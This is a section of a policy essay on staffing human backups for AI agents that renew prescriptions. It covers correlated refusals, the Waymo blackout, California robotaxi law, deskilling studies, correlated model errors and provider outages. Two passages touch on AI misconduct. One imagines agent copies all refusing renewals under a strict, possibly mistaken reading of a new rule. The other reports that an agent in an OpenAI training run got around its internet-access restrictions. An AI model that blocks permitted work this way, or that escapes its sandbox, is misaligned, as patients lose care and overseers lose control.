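All copies of an agent stop when a provider withdraws the underlying model or the provider's computers go down. Refusals look more like individual decisions, and among human workers they largely are. If the clinic company ordered 50 clinicians to steer patients to one drug maker's product, some would refuse at once, some would comply, and others would call a lawyer or read the message late. The company would lose part of its workforce over several days and might have time to withdraw the order.

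Copies of an agent built on the same model have the same training and, in this case, receive the same new instructions. If one copy concludes that the order is illegal, most of the others will probably do the same as soon as they get their next patient.

Refusals can also cluster when the deployer has done nothing wrong. Suppose a state issues an ambiguous new rule on which drugs a patient can renew without a new examination. Clinicians and their lawyers would interpret it differently at first and settle on a common practice over some weeks. An agent designed to follow the law might adopt a strict, possibly mistaken reading on the first day, and its copies would then refuse the same renewals in every clinic that uses the model.

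This argument is an inference from how the systems work, and none of the staffing models above tests it. Copies of a model also don't always agree, because their answers can vary between runs and patients' records differ. A borderline legal order might therefore stop only half the renewals, but covering that half would still take 18 seats, as the table above shows. An average refusal rate is a poor guide to staffing unless the deployer also knows how strongly refusals cluster.

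A deployer can reduce the clustering when it controls the change. If the clinic company gave new instructions to 5 percent of its copies first, a refusal would create a load of 1.4, which five seats could easily handle. The company could also test the agent on old cases under a new legal rule before the rule took effect. Neither precaution helps when the provider's service fails without warning.

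### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Robotaxis provide data on many automated systems needing human help at the same time. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants had never been idle, they could have spent less than two minutes on each ride on average.

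Such a small team can work only if most rides need little or no help and the cars that do need it request it at different times. How often cars request help is not public. When Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to answer. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can work out the offered load or tell how much spare capacity 70 assistants provide.

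On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights along major routes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested.

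Waymo's vehicles stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that it take its cars off the streets. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

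In a hypothetical case where 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment and each answer takes a minute, 70 assistants would need about 14 minutes to reach the last car in the queue. Spread evenly over a day, the same requests would keep less than one assistant busy.

Waymo responded mainly by trying to prevent the spike. It gave the cars more information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections with fewer requests to remote assistants, and it promised to improve its emergency planning and training for first responders. It didn't list hiring more assistants among its steps. This is sensible if the software update works, because it costs less than keeping hundreds of people ready for a rare event. But the update addresses power cuts, and the next spike may have a cause that Waymo hasn't prepared for.

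The blackout shows that a pool sized for independent requests can fail when the requests share a cause. It is a much weaker guide to how large a backup should be, because Waymo's assistants don't replace the driving software. They answer a question, the software decides whether to accept the advice, and the car drives on. A standby clinician has to do the whole renewal. If Waymo's software refused to drive at all, even 700 assistants giving advice would not move a single car, and somebody would have to go out to each one. (Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour.)

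A robotaxi can also stop fairly safely. Companies told Markey's office that a car that loses contact with its remote staff will typically pull over and wait, and a passenger can often find another taxi. A man with epilepsy who has taken his last tablet can't safely wait for more, and he has no similar substitute. Both differences suggest that one person for every 43 agents would be far too few where people had to do the agents' whole job.

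### What California requires

Before the blackout, California had passed a law on how robotaxi companies must deal with emergency services, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) turned it into detailed rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. This duty took effect on 1 July 2026, and according to the Assembly Transportation Committee, whoever answers must know the vehicle's situation. The 30-second limit also applies to a voice link that emergency workers can use at the car.

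A small team could meet this requirement. Even if all 31 calls during the blackout had come within five hours and each had taken ten minutes, they would have kept about one person busy. The rule keeps a police officer from spending 53 minutes on hold, but it does not require enough staff to answer the cars' own requests.

The DMV's rules will also produce better records of simultaneous stops. Companies must report when a vehicle becomes immobilised in traffic, and whether several of their vehicles stopped at once. But a vehicle counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve or drive it. Many of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco might not meet that definition, because the committee notes that the cars went on to complete their trips. A company could therefore have a severe backlog of requests and report very little of it.

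A second law, Senate Bill 1246, goes further. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and its requirements start on 1 July 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires manufacturers to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. If this requirement is taken literally, no shared pool of assistants can guarantee to meet it. In the Erlang C formula, adding assistants lowers the probability of a wait but never brings it to zero, so only one assistant per car would be certain to be enough.

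The law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, but each manufacturer works out that maximum from its own hazard analysis and planning. A company that assumes cars will request help independently of one another will calculate a far lower maximum than one that plans for another blackout. The law also excuses slow responses when a wider telecommunications failure outside the manufacturer's control cuts the cars' mobile connection. A long power cut could plausibly cause such a failure, so the staffing duty may not apply in some of the emergencies that prompted it.

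The law defines a fleetwide failure as one in which shared software, communications or another shared system stops, or is likely to stop, a substantial number of a manufacturer's vehicles in one area. The manufacturer must then tell local authorities where the vehicles are and, where appropriate, send technicians to any it can't recover remotely. An earlier version of the definition included any event that could affect multiple vehicles. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) that this could flood emergency services with minor notices.

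Of the law's requirements, sending technicians comes closest to a real backup. Writing on behalf of the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) explains in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies previously had no duty to help at the scene, and local emergency workers could end up dealing with the vehicle. The public in effect provided the backup for free. From July 2028, manufacturers must dispatch a technician immediately after a crash or an obstruction, or when an emergency official asks for one. The DMV must set guidelines for arrival times that consider whether a company has enough technicians for several incidents at once.

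Another provision requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who only provides information or advice. The new law makes the same distinction and applies the location rule only to drivers. According to Markey's office, half of Waymo's assistants work overseas. Because they only advise, the company can apparently keep them there.

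GovBuddy's summary of the bill also describes a minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. That ratio is not in the enacted text and seems to come from an earlier draft. If it had applied to Waymo's whole fleet, the company would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. At an illustrative $25 an hour, the extra 930 would have cost about $17 million a month, or nearly $10 a ride. A fixed ratio like this could well have erased the savings from removing the driver. It would also have required the same number of staff whether requests came independently or together, as in a blackout.

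The official cost estimates help little in judging what legislators passed instead. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) put the DMV's one-time cost of writing new rules at about $115,000, but that state expense excludes the companies' wages. By July the Assembly committee was listing the bill's fiscal effect as unknown because legislators had changed it so much.

The penalties give some idea of how much a company would be willing to spend. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch a technician as required, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. If each of the 31 calls in San Francisco had concerned a different vehicle, and a court had imposed both maximum penalties every time, the total would have been $465,000, slightly more than the yearly price of one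 seat in the invented example. A company that expected such a blackout once a year would not hire a large standby crew to avoid that bill. The DMV's power to reduce a company's fleet or restrict its hours is probably a stronger incentive.

### Sharing standby staff between firms

Firms that can't afford enough standby staff of their own could share them, just as two small clinics in the invented example did better by sharing one seat. Suppose there are ten companies, each the size of the clinic company. If each kept its own standby staff, it would need two seats to keep waits rare when the agents are running normally, or 20 seats across all ten. By the Erlang C formula, a joint pool of seven seats would give patients slightly better service than those 20.

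The pool would be even more valuable in a total stop. If the companies' agents stop independently, the pool can plan for one total stop at a time. If each company had one total stop a year, lasting a day and falling at random, only about one stop in 20 would overlap with another. During a total stop, the load would be 27.4 for the company whose agent has stopped, plus 2.5 for the other nine companies' ordinary halts. Square-root staffing gives 36 seats. Each company would pay $131,400 a month for its share of 3.6 seats and save a net $668,600. That is more than it would save with five seats of its own, which could not cover a total stop.

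Pooling is the best answer so far to the cost objection, but it depends on the stops being independent. If all ten companies use the same model and its provider withdraws it, the load is 274. The pool would then need 291 seats, or about 29 per company, which is more than the 22 or so at which each company breaks even. A pool of 36 could handle only 13 percent of the requests.

A pool costs less if its members use more than one model. If five companies used one model and five used another, the pool would need about 151 seats to cover the withdrawal of either. Each company would pay for 15 seats and still save about $249,000 a month. With more models, the cost would fall further. A pool could reasonably charge a higher fee to a company whose model many other members already use, but it would first have to find out which model each company uses. Two agents sold under different names may run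 on the same model, and a clinic that buys one may not know which model it runs on.

Whether a shared model matters depends on why the agents stop. If the clinic company's agent refuses an order to favour one drug maker, the other nine companies' agents keep working, even if they use the same model, because they received no such order. A shared pool can handle that kind of refusal well. It is much less reliable when a provider's service fails or a new legal rule takes effect for everyone. Agents that use different models might even stop together over a new rule, because agents designed to follow the law should all refuse something that has plainly become illegal.

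California's law already allows some sharing. A manufacturer can hire technicians from an outside firm that employs at least 50 of them, or use a contractor that relies on tow operators who already work with police or transport agencies. The Assembly committee thought an earlier version of the 50-person threshold might be arbitrary and could rule out a smaller towing company closer to the scene. A more serious problem would arise if several robotaxi companies in one city hired the same firm. Even if their software were entirely different, a blackout would affect all their cars at once, and the police would want the tow trucks too. A regulator that lets a company count shared staff towards its backup should therefore check which events would make everyone who relies on them need them at the same time.

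## The cost of keeping backup staff able to do the work

The seat counts so far assume that whoever fills a seat can still renew five prescriptions an hour and spot one that would harm the patient. That is reasonable in the agent's first month. After the agent has done nearly all the renewals for two years, a clinician on standby will probably be slower and may not know about newer drug interactions.

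Slower staff cost more because more of them are needed. In the invented example, five seats are about right when the agent halts on a tenth of renewals. If clinicians are out of practice and need 18 minutes per renewal instead of 12, the share of patients with halted renewals who have to wait rises from 18 to 60 percent. Two more seats would make waits short again, at a cost of $73,000 a month, but they would not help an out-of-practice clinician notice a dangerous prescription.

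### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) work out how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. Its staff look for errors in some piece of work, such as changes to software, with help from an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. How well they tell bad work from good depends on a quantity called d′:

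d′² = 0.25 + K + G

K is the staff's skill at this task. G is what the checker adds, and it drops to zero when the checker fails. The 0.25 is what people could manage with no training in the task. The chance of catching an error is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 is the threshold at which staff wrongly reject 5 percent of sound work.

Skill fades by 15 percent each period unless the organisation replaces it. The organisation can pay for training or have people do some routine work by hand, which is slower than automating it. Either way, the new skill counts only from the next period. The organisation picks the mix that minimises the cost of upkeep plus the harm from missed errors. It bears all of that harm itself, so it has no incentive to neglect skills and leave others to bear the consequences.

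Gan and Gan compare three checkers, each after a long stretch without a failure:

| Checker (model results) | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Errors caught with checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

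With the best checker, one more unit of skill would raise detection by only about 0.2 percentage points on an ordinary day. It would add about 16 points at the start of an interruption, but interruptions are uncommon, so the organisation decides that the skill isn't worth its cost. On average it is right. Over a long history of working and interrupted periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other organisation.

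### The price of a minimum standard

A regulator might care more about what happens when the checker fails than about average performance. Gan and Gan therefore require the organisation to always keep enough skill to catch at least half of all errors if the checker fails. With the two weaker checkers, this requirement adds nothing to the optimised cost because the organisation already keeps that much skill. With the best checker, it adds 0.106 per period to an optimised cost of 0.701, or about 15 percent.

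Even with the 50 percent floor, an organisation with the best checker has a cost of 0.807 per period, a third less than the 1.203 it would have with the middle one. The floor cancels only about a fifth of the saving from upgrading. This is an encouraging answer to the cost objection, but catching half of all errors is a lenient standard. Catching 90 percent without the checker would require a skill level of 8.31, nearly three and a half times what the 50 percent floor requires, so a floor strict enough for prescribing would cost a good deal more.

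The floor matters more when others bear most of the harm. An organisation that has the middle checker and bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors, instead of 50 percent, when the checker fails. In the invented example, the clinic company bears a fifth of the harm from a total stop, so it has a similar reason to let its standby staff lose their skills.

A promise to retrain staff when something goes wrong can't replace a floor on their skill. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, a tenth of skill fades each period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to help. Staff who start at 1 will fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training takes effect. To still have a skill level of 1 after three periods, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. If 15 percent faded each period, as in the table, they would need to start at 1.63. They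 can start with less if training is already under way when the checker fails.

### From checking work to taking it over

All these figures come from a model of people checking work, and Gan and Gan chose the model's numbers for illustration. Standby staff take over work rather than check it, so some of the results may not apply to them.

The fall from 75.0 to 21.5 percent depends on people contributing while the checker works, because that is when a better checker makes their skill less useful. Standby clinicians contribute only once the agent stops, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that if people mattered only during failures, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. Standby clinicians still lose practice because the agent does the renewals, and their employer has less reason to pay for practice if a better agent halts less often.

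The arithmetic of fading skills and late training does apply to renewing prescriptions, provided that this skill fades without use and takes time to rebuild. Detection is also part of the job, since a clinician who renews by hand has to notice dangerous drug combinations. But the clinician must notice them quickly enough to get to the next patient, and the model does not measure speed. Taking over may be easier than the model suggests if a stop lasts for weeks, because clinicians who renew prescriptions all day regain their skill as they work and can start with a smaller margin than 1.372 implies.

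### What happened in colonoscopy

There is little direct evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured this loss among clinicians. That study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas less often after their centres had introduced it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres started using software that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in roughly the three months before and after its arrival. Doctors found at least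 one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The fall is large, but lost skill is only one possible cause. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software over the whole period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They adjusted for patients'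 age and sex, but other differences could remain. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, fewer than before it arrived. Either a busier schedule or lost skill could explain both declines.

The doctors may instead have moved their attention elsewhere. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the software is off or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues, replying to this and other letters, described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

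A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before they had the software and 30.0 percent after it was removed. Among experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3 to 27.2 percent. That difference could easily be chance, but the margin of error also allows for a fall to about 23 percent.

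The two results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is also reassuring, since detection without the software kept improving, according to the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). But Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway.

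Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study shows what happens to people who stop doing the work. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and even when they used it, they still handled the camera and made the decisions. A standby clinician might not renew any prescriptions for months. If three months of part-time assistance did reduce detection by six percentage points, full automation should worry a regulator more. Even if it did not, the Norwegian result is only slightly reassuring about people who get no practice.

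### Buying skill by the hour

Some regulators already require regular practice, without waiting for better evidence. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. That is 56 or 60 hours, or about 20 a month. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take a test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

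The rule for airline pilots is lighter. To serve, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. This keeps pilots practised in a few critical manoeuvres but hardly covers the rest of a flight, which the autopilot mostly handles. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

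Recent practice seems worth paying for. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. So hiring veterans for standby may not be enough to keep a clinic company's backup staff able to do the work. The test was observational, however, and doesn't show how many hours of practice a company's own staff need.

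### Practice hours in the invented example

Suppose each standby clinician in the invented example needs 20 hours of practice a month, a figure taken from the reactor rule for lack of a better one. A full-time clinician works about 146 hours a month, so staffing one seat around the clock takes five people, and staffing five seats takes 25. Together they need 500 hours of practice a month, which costs $25,000 at $50 an hour. If the company's $100,000 for handover systems and practice already includes this amount, its net saving stays at $617,500 a month. Doubling the requirement to 40 hours would add another $25,000 and reduce the net saving to $592,500.

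The clinicians may get some of this practice when the agent halts. If it halts on 10 percent of renewals, each of the 25 clinicians gets 80 hours of real work a month and needs no extra practice. At 1 percent, each gets eight hours, and at 0.1 percent, less than one. A company with a very reliable agent therefore has to pay for practice that its clinicians would get from their normal work if the agent were mediocre.

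The cost of practice depends on how many people must stay in practice, even if each is rarely on standby. Having standby clinicians do other useful work, as described earlier, can reduce the cost of seats. But if the company spreads five seats over 100 clinicians who mostly see other patients, all 100 need practice. The table assumes that halts are too rare to provide that practice and that handover systems still cost $75,000.

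| Arrangement (invented example) | People in practice | Monthly cost of practice | Net saving per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seats, full-time standby staff | 25 | $25,000 | $617,500 |
| Five seats, spread over 100 clinicians | 100 | $100,000 | $542,500 |
| 33 seats, full-time standby staff | 165 | $165,000 | −$544,500 |
| Five seats, plus 28 clinicians on call at any hour | 165 | $165,000 | $375,300 |

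The bottom row gives the cost of another way to cover a total stop, when every copy of the agent halts. Because the company also runs clinics, it doesn't have to pay all 33 clinicians to wait. It could fill five standby seats, keep another 140 of its clinicians in practice, and call 28 of them away from other work during a stop. The row includes on-call pay of a tenth of their wage. Keeping a clinician in practice costs $1,000 a month, whereas a full-time standby place costs $7,300.

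This works only if the other patients can wait while their doctors renew prescriptions. The company would have to cancel appointments during a stop, a loss the table leaves out. A business that only renews prescriptions has no doctors on other work to reassign. For a clinic group, though, the cheapest protection against a rare total stop may be to keep many people able to do the work and pay only a few of them to wait.

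### Whether rotation or simulation is enough

Rotating standby clinicians through real work could lower this cost. Those on full-time standby are already on duty, so they could take 20 hours of renewals a month from the agent and drop them as soon as a halt came. This would save the clinic company the $25,000 for practice. The small clinic in the invented example has one seat and loses $1,500 a month. If half of the $10,000 it spends on handover and practice goes to practice, rotation would save it $5,000 and turn that loss into a $3,500 gain.

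In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call on companies that deploy agents to adopt rotation policies and to preserve the skills of the people who oversee them. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off.

Routine renewals won't prepare staff for rare cases, some of which will come up during a total stop. Simulation can provide some of that practice. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did, but they warn that exercises may not reproduce the range of cases in real work. They also cite simulator tests in which pilots kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Renewing a prescription is nearly all thinking, so staff may need more practice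 than the modest requirements for pilots suggest.

Reviewing the agent's output is a convenient job for standby staff, but it may be a poor substitute for practice. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, radiation oncology staff spent a year working with an AI planning system and reviewing its plans. Planning became 15 percent faster, but one specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The study had 42 participants and relied largely on self-reports, so it can't show how much skill they lost. Still, a rule that counted review hours as practice would be risky. Having reviewers decide some cases before they see the agent's answer would be safer.

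A regulator could test skill directly instead of counting hours. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors among sound cases and measuring how many of the errors staff catch without help. With 100 cases of each kind, the test can distinguish staff who catch half of all errors from staff who catch 90 percent, but it can't reliably detect how much skill fades in one period. The test would take each clinician 40 hours at 12 minutes a case. Testing all 25 clinicians once a year would cost the clinic company $50,000, or about $4,200 a month, which is affordable. Testing them every month would cost twice as much as the practice.

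## Second systems and the handover of unfinished tasks

A second automated system requires no practice hours or standby wages. If it can take over when the agent stops, it could replace most of the standby clinicians in the invented example. Whether it can take over depends largely on whether the same cause would stop both systems.

### What a second agent might save

Suppose the clinic company connects another vendor's agent to its records and pharmacies, and spends $30,000 a month to keep that agent licensed, tested and up to date. There seems to be no published figure for this expense, so the amount is invented, like the rest of the example. The company also keeps two seats for renewals that neither agent can do. If handover and practice still cost $100,000, the company saves a net $697,000 a month, compared with $617,500 with five seats and no second agent.

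The difference is much larger if the first agent stops completely, which would overwhelm five clinicians. The second agent could handle nearly all of the requests at about a dollar each, whereas a standby team large enough to do so would cost more than the first agent saves. The company can also check that the second agent still works by sending it a few percent of ordinary renewals. This costs almost nothing extra because the company would have paid for the first agent to process them anyway.

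If people must check the first agent's output, they must presumably check the second agent's too. They would therefore still be reviewing during a stop, and the company could no longer count them as standby staff.

### When both systems fail together

If two systems fail independently, each with probability p, they fail together with probability p². At p = 1 percent, that is 0.01 percent, or one renewal in 10,000. But real systems have some causes of failure in common. Engineers write β for the share of each system's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other. (This β has nothing to do with the one in square-root staffing.) The joint rate is then

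P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² ≈ βp

The squared term covers failures that coincide by chance, and it is usually small enough to ignore. With p = 1 percent and β = 10 percent, the two systems fail together about 0.108 percent of the time, nearly 11 times as often as if they were independent. At the clinic company, clinicians would have 108 renewals a month left to handle instead of ten, still far fewer than the 1,000 they would have without a second agent.

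A third system barely helps if the same common causes also stop it, since the joint rate falls only to just over 0.1 percent. Halving β would cut the rate to about 0.06 percent. A deployer should therefore make its second system more different from the first before buying a third.

β also determines whether a second agent is better than more clinicians. In the earlier illustration, one total stop a year cost the company $1 million and patients and hospitals $4 million, and five seats prevented all of it. Suppose the second agent with two seats also prevents all of this harm, unless it stops too, in which case it prevents none. Counting everyone's losses, this arrangement is better than five seats as long as β is below about 19 percent. Counting only the company's losses, it is better up to about 95 percent.

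The gap is so wide because the company saves the same amount on clinicians whatever β is, but bears only a fifth of the harm when both agents stop. If a rule accepted any second system as a backup, companies would have good reason to buy cheap ones that stop whenever the first agent does.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several such versions run side by side and the system uses the majority's answer. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, notes that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one.

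The classic evidence against independence comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

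Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 percent of the tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 126 times expected if they had failed independently.

The students worked separately but still made the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several programs appeared at both universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

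The results for individual pairs of programs matter most for choosing a backup. One program failed 2,297 times. A second failed 97 times, but 94 of those failures were on tests that the first also failed. A third failed 260 times but never on the same test as the first, so it would have been the better backup for the first program even though it failed more often than the second.

The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Its supporters still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained that some critics had misdescribed their work. They also doubted that many projects could afford to duplicate a whole system, and thought engineers would more likely duplicate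 only the most critical functions.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence when software must be extremely reliable. The clinic company's ordinary halts are frequent enough to avoid this problem. If the company ran a month of old renewals through both agents, it could easily tell 10 joint failures from 100. Total stops are too rare for such a test, so the company has to look for causes the two systems share.

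### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Different AI companies train their models from different written specifications, but they use much of the same public text and similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

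On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models of similar accuracy from different companies. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so a deployer that buys the best model from each of two vendors may get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

These percentages don't estimate β, because they count only questions that both models got wrong, and the deployer needs to know how often the second model fails when the first one does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer by taking every pair of answers in which at least one model is wrong and measuring how often both give the same wrong answer. Because some wrong options attract nearly every model, it compares this rate with the rate that other models' answers would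 predict. A clinic company could use a similar measure on its old cases.

Smaller studies had similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All the models got the same six wrong, and their shared wrong answers tended to be confident. With so few questions, some of this agreement could be chance.

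Most of the models in these studies are now well behind the best, and no study measured whether models refuse or break down on the same tasks. Still, if one agent halts on a patient's complicated medication list, another vendor's agent may well struggle with it too. A β of 10 percent looks optimistic for such halts.

### Withdrawals and outages

When a vendor withdraws a model, whether the second system is still available matters far more than whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

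On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with access through other companies' cloud platforms to follow.

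The suspension of Claude Fable 5 affected every customer using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that export controls could also apply to models inside autonomous agents and companies' internal tools. Buying through an intermediary did not preserve access. Vercel, which sells access to many vendors' models through one gateway, also suspended Fable 5 for all its users, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

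If the hypothetical agent had run on Fable 5, about 59,000 renewals would have come due during the suspension, and five seats could have handled 10,800 of them. But the order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so a clinic that could switch its agent to an older one, such as Claude Opus 4.8, could have kept working without changing vendors. The suspension was therefore more a test of dependence on one model than on one vendor, and a mild one, since few businesses could have come to rely on a three-day-old model for essential work.

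Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller system that screens requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block more harmless coding requests. One group's debugging score for the model fell from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, though nobody had independently verified the result. A deployer should therefore retest a restored model before returning work to it.

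OpenAI's pause in September 2026 seems to have been less bad for customers than it sounded. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Inference means running a model, and tool use lets an agent send a renewal instead of just writing about one.

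The 11-day pause apparently affected only OpenAI's own work, so it is not evidence that deployers suffered. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* both report that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, and neither mentions customers losing access. The pause does suggest that a vendor could one day withdraw tool use and leave the rest of a model running. The clinic company's agent could then still prepare renewals, but clinicians would have to send them.

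Ordinary outages are a better test of dependence on one vendor. In June 2025, availability of OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, fell to 75 percent, and OpenAI took about 15 hours to restore all its services. Switching to an older model from the same vendor might not have helped. But outages don't always affect deployers. OpenAI (2025) reported that a networking supplier's faulty update disrupted its websites in November 2025 while the API kept working.

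A second vendor can be down at the same time as the first. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that on one day in September 2026, Anthropic's problems started at about 13:23 UTC and OpenAI's shortly before 15:00. The overlap may have been a coincidence. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem without naming an outside supplier, and BTW Media reports that during another incident OpenAI was working on a mitigation with an unnamed supplier. A deployer can't estimate β for its two vendors if neither discloses its suppliers, so a regulator may have to request that information on the deployer's behalf.

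The second vendor may also be running but have no spare capacity. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to a $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for its GPT-6 Astra model had strained its capacity, as Osmonbekov reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026). That plan was not a service for hospitals, and 137 renewals an hour is a tiny load for a large vendor. But if a popular model disappeared, many businesses would turn to its few rivals within hours, and a deployer that signed its backup contract only then might have to wait. Reserving capacity in advance would avoid this, but the deployer would again be paying for idle capacity.

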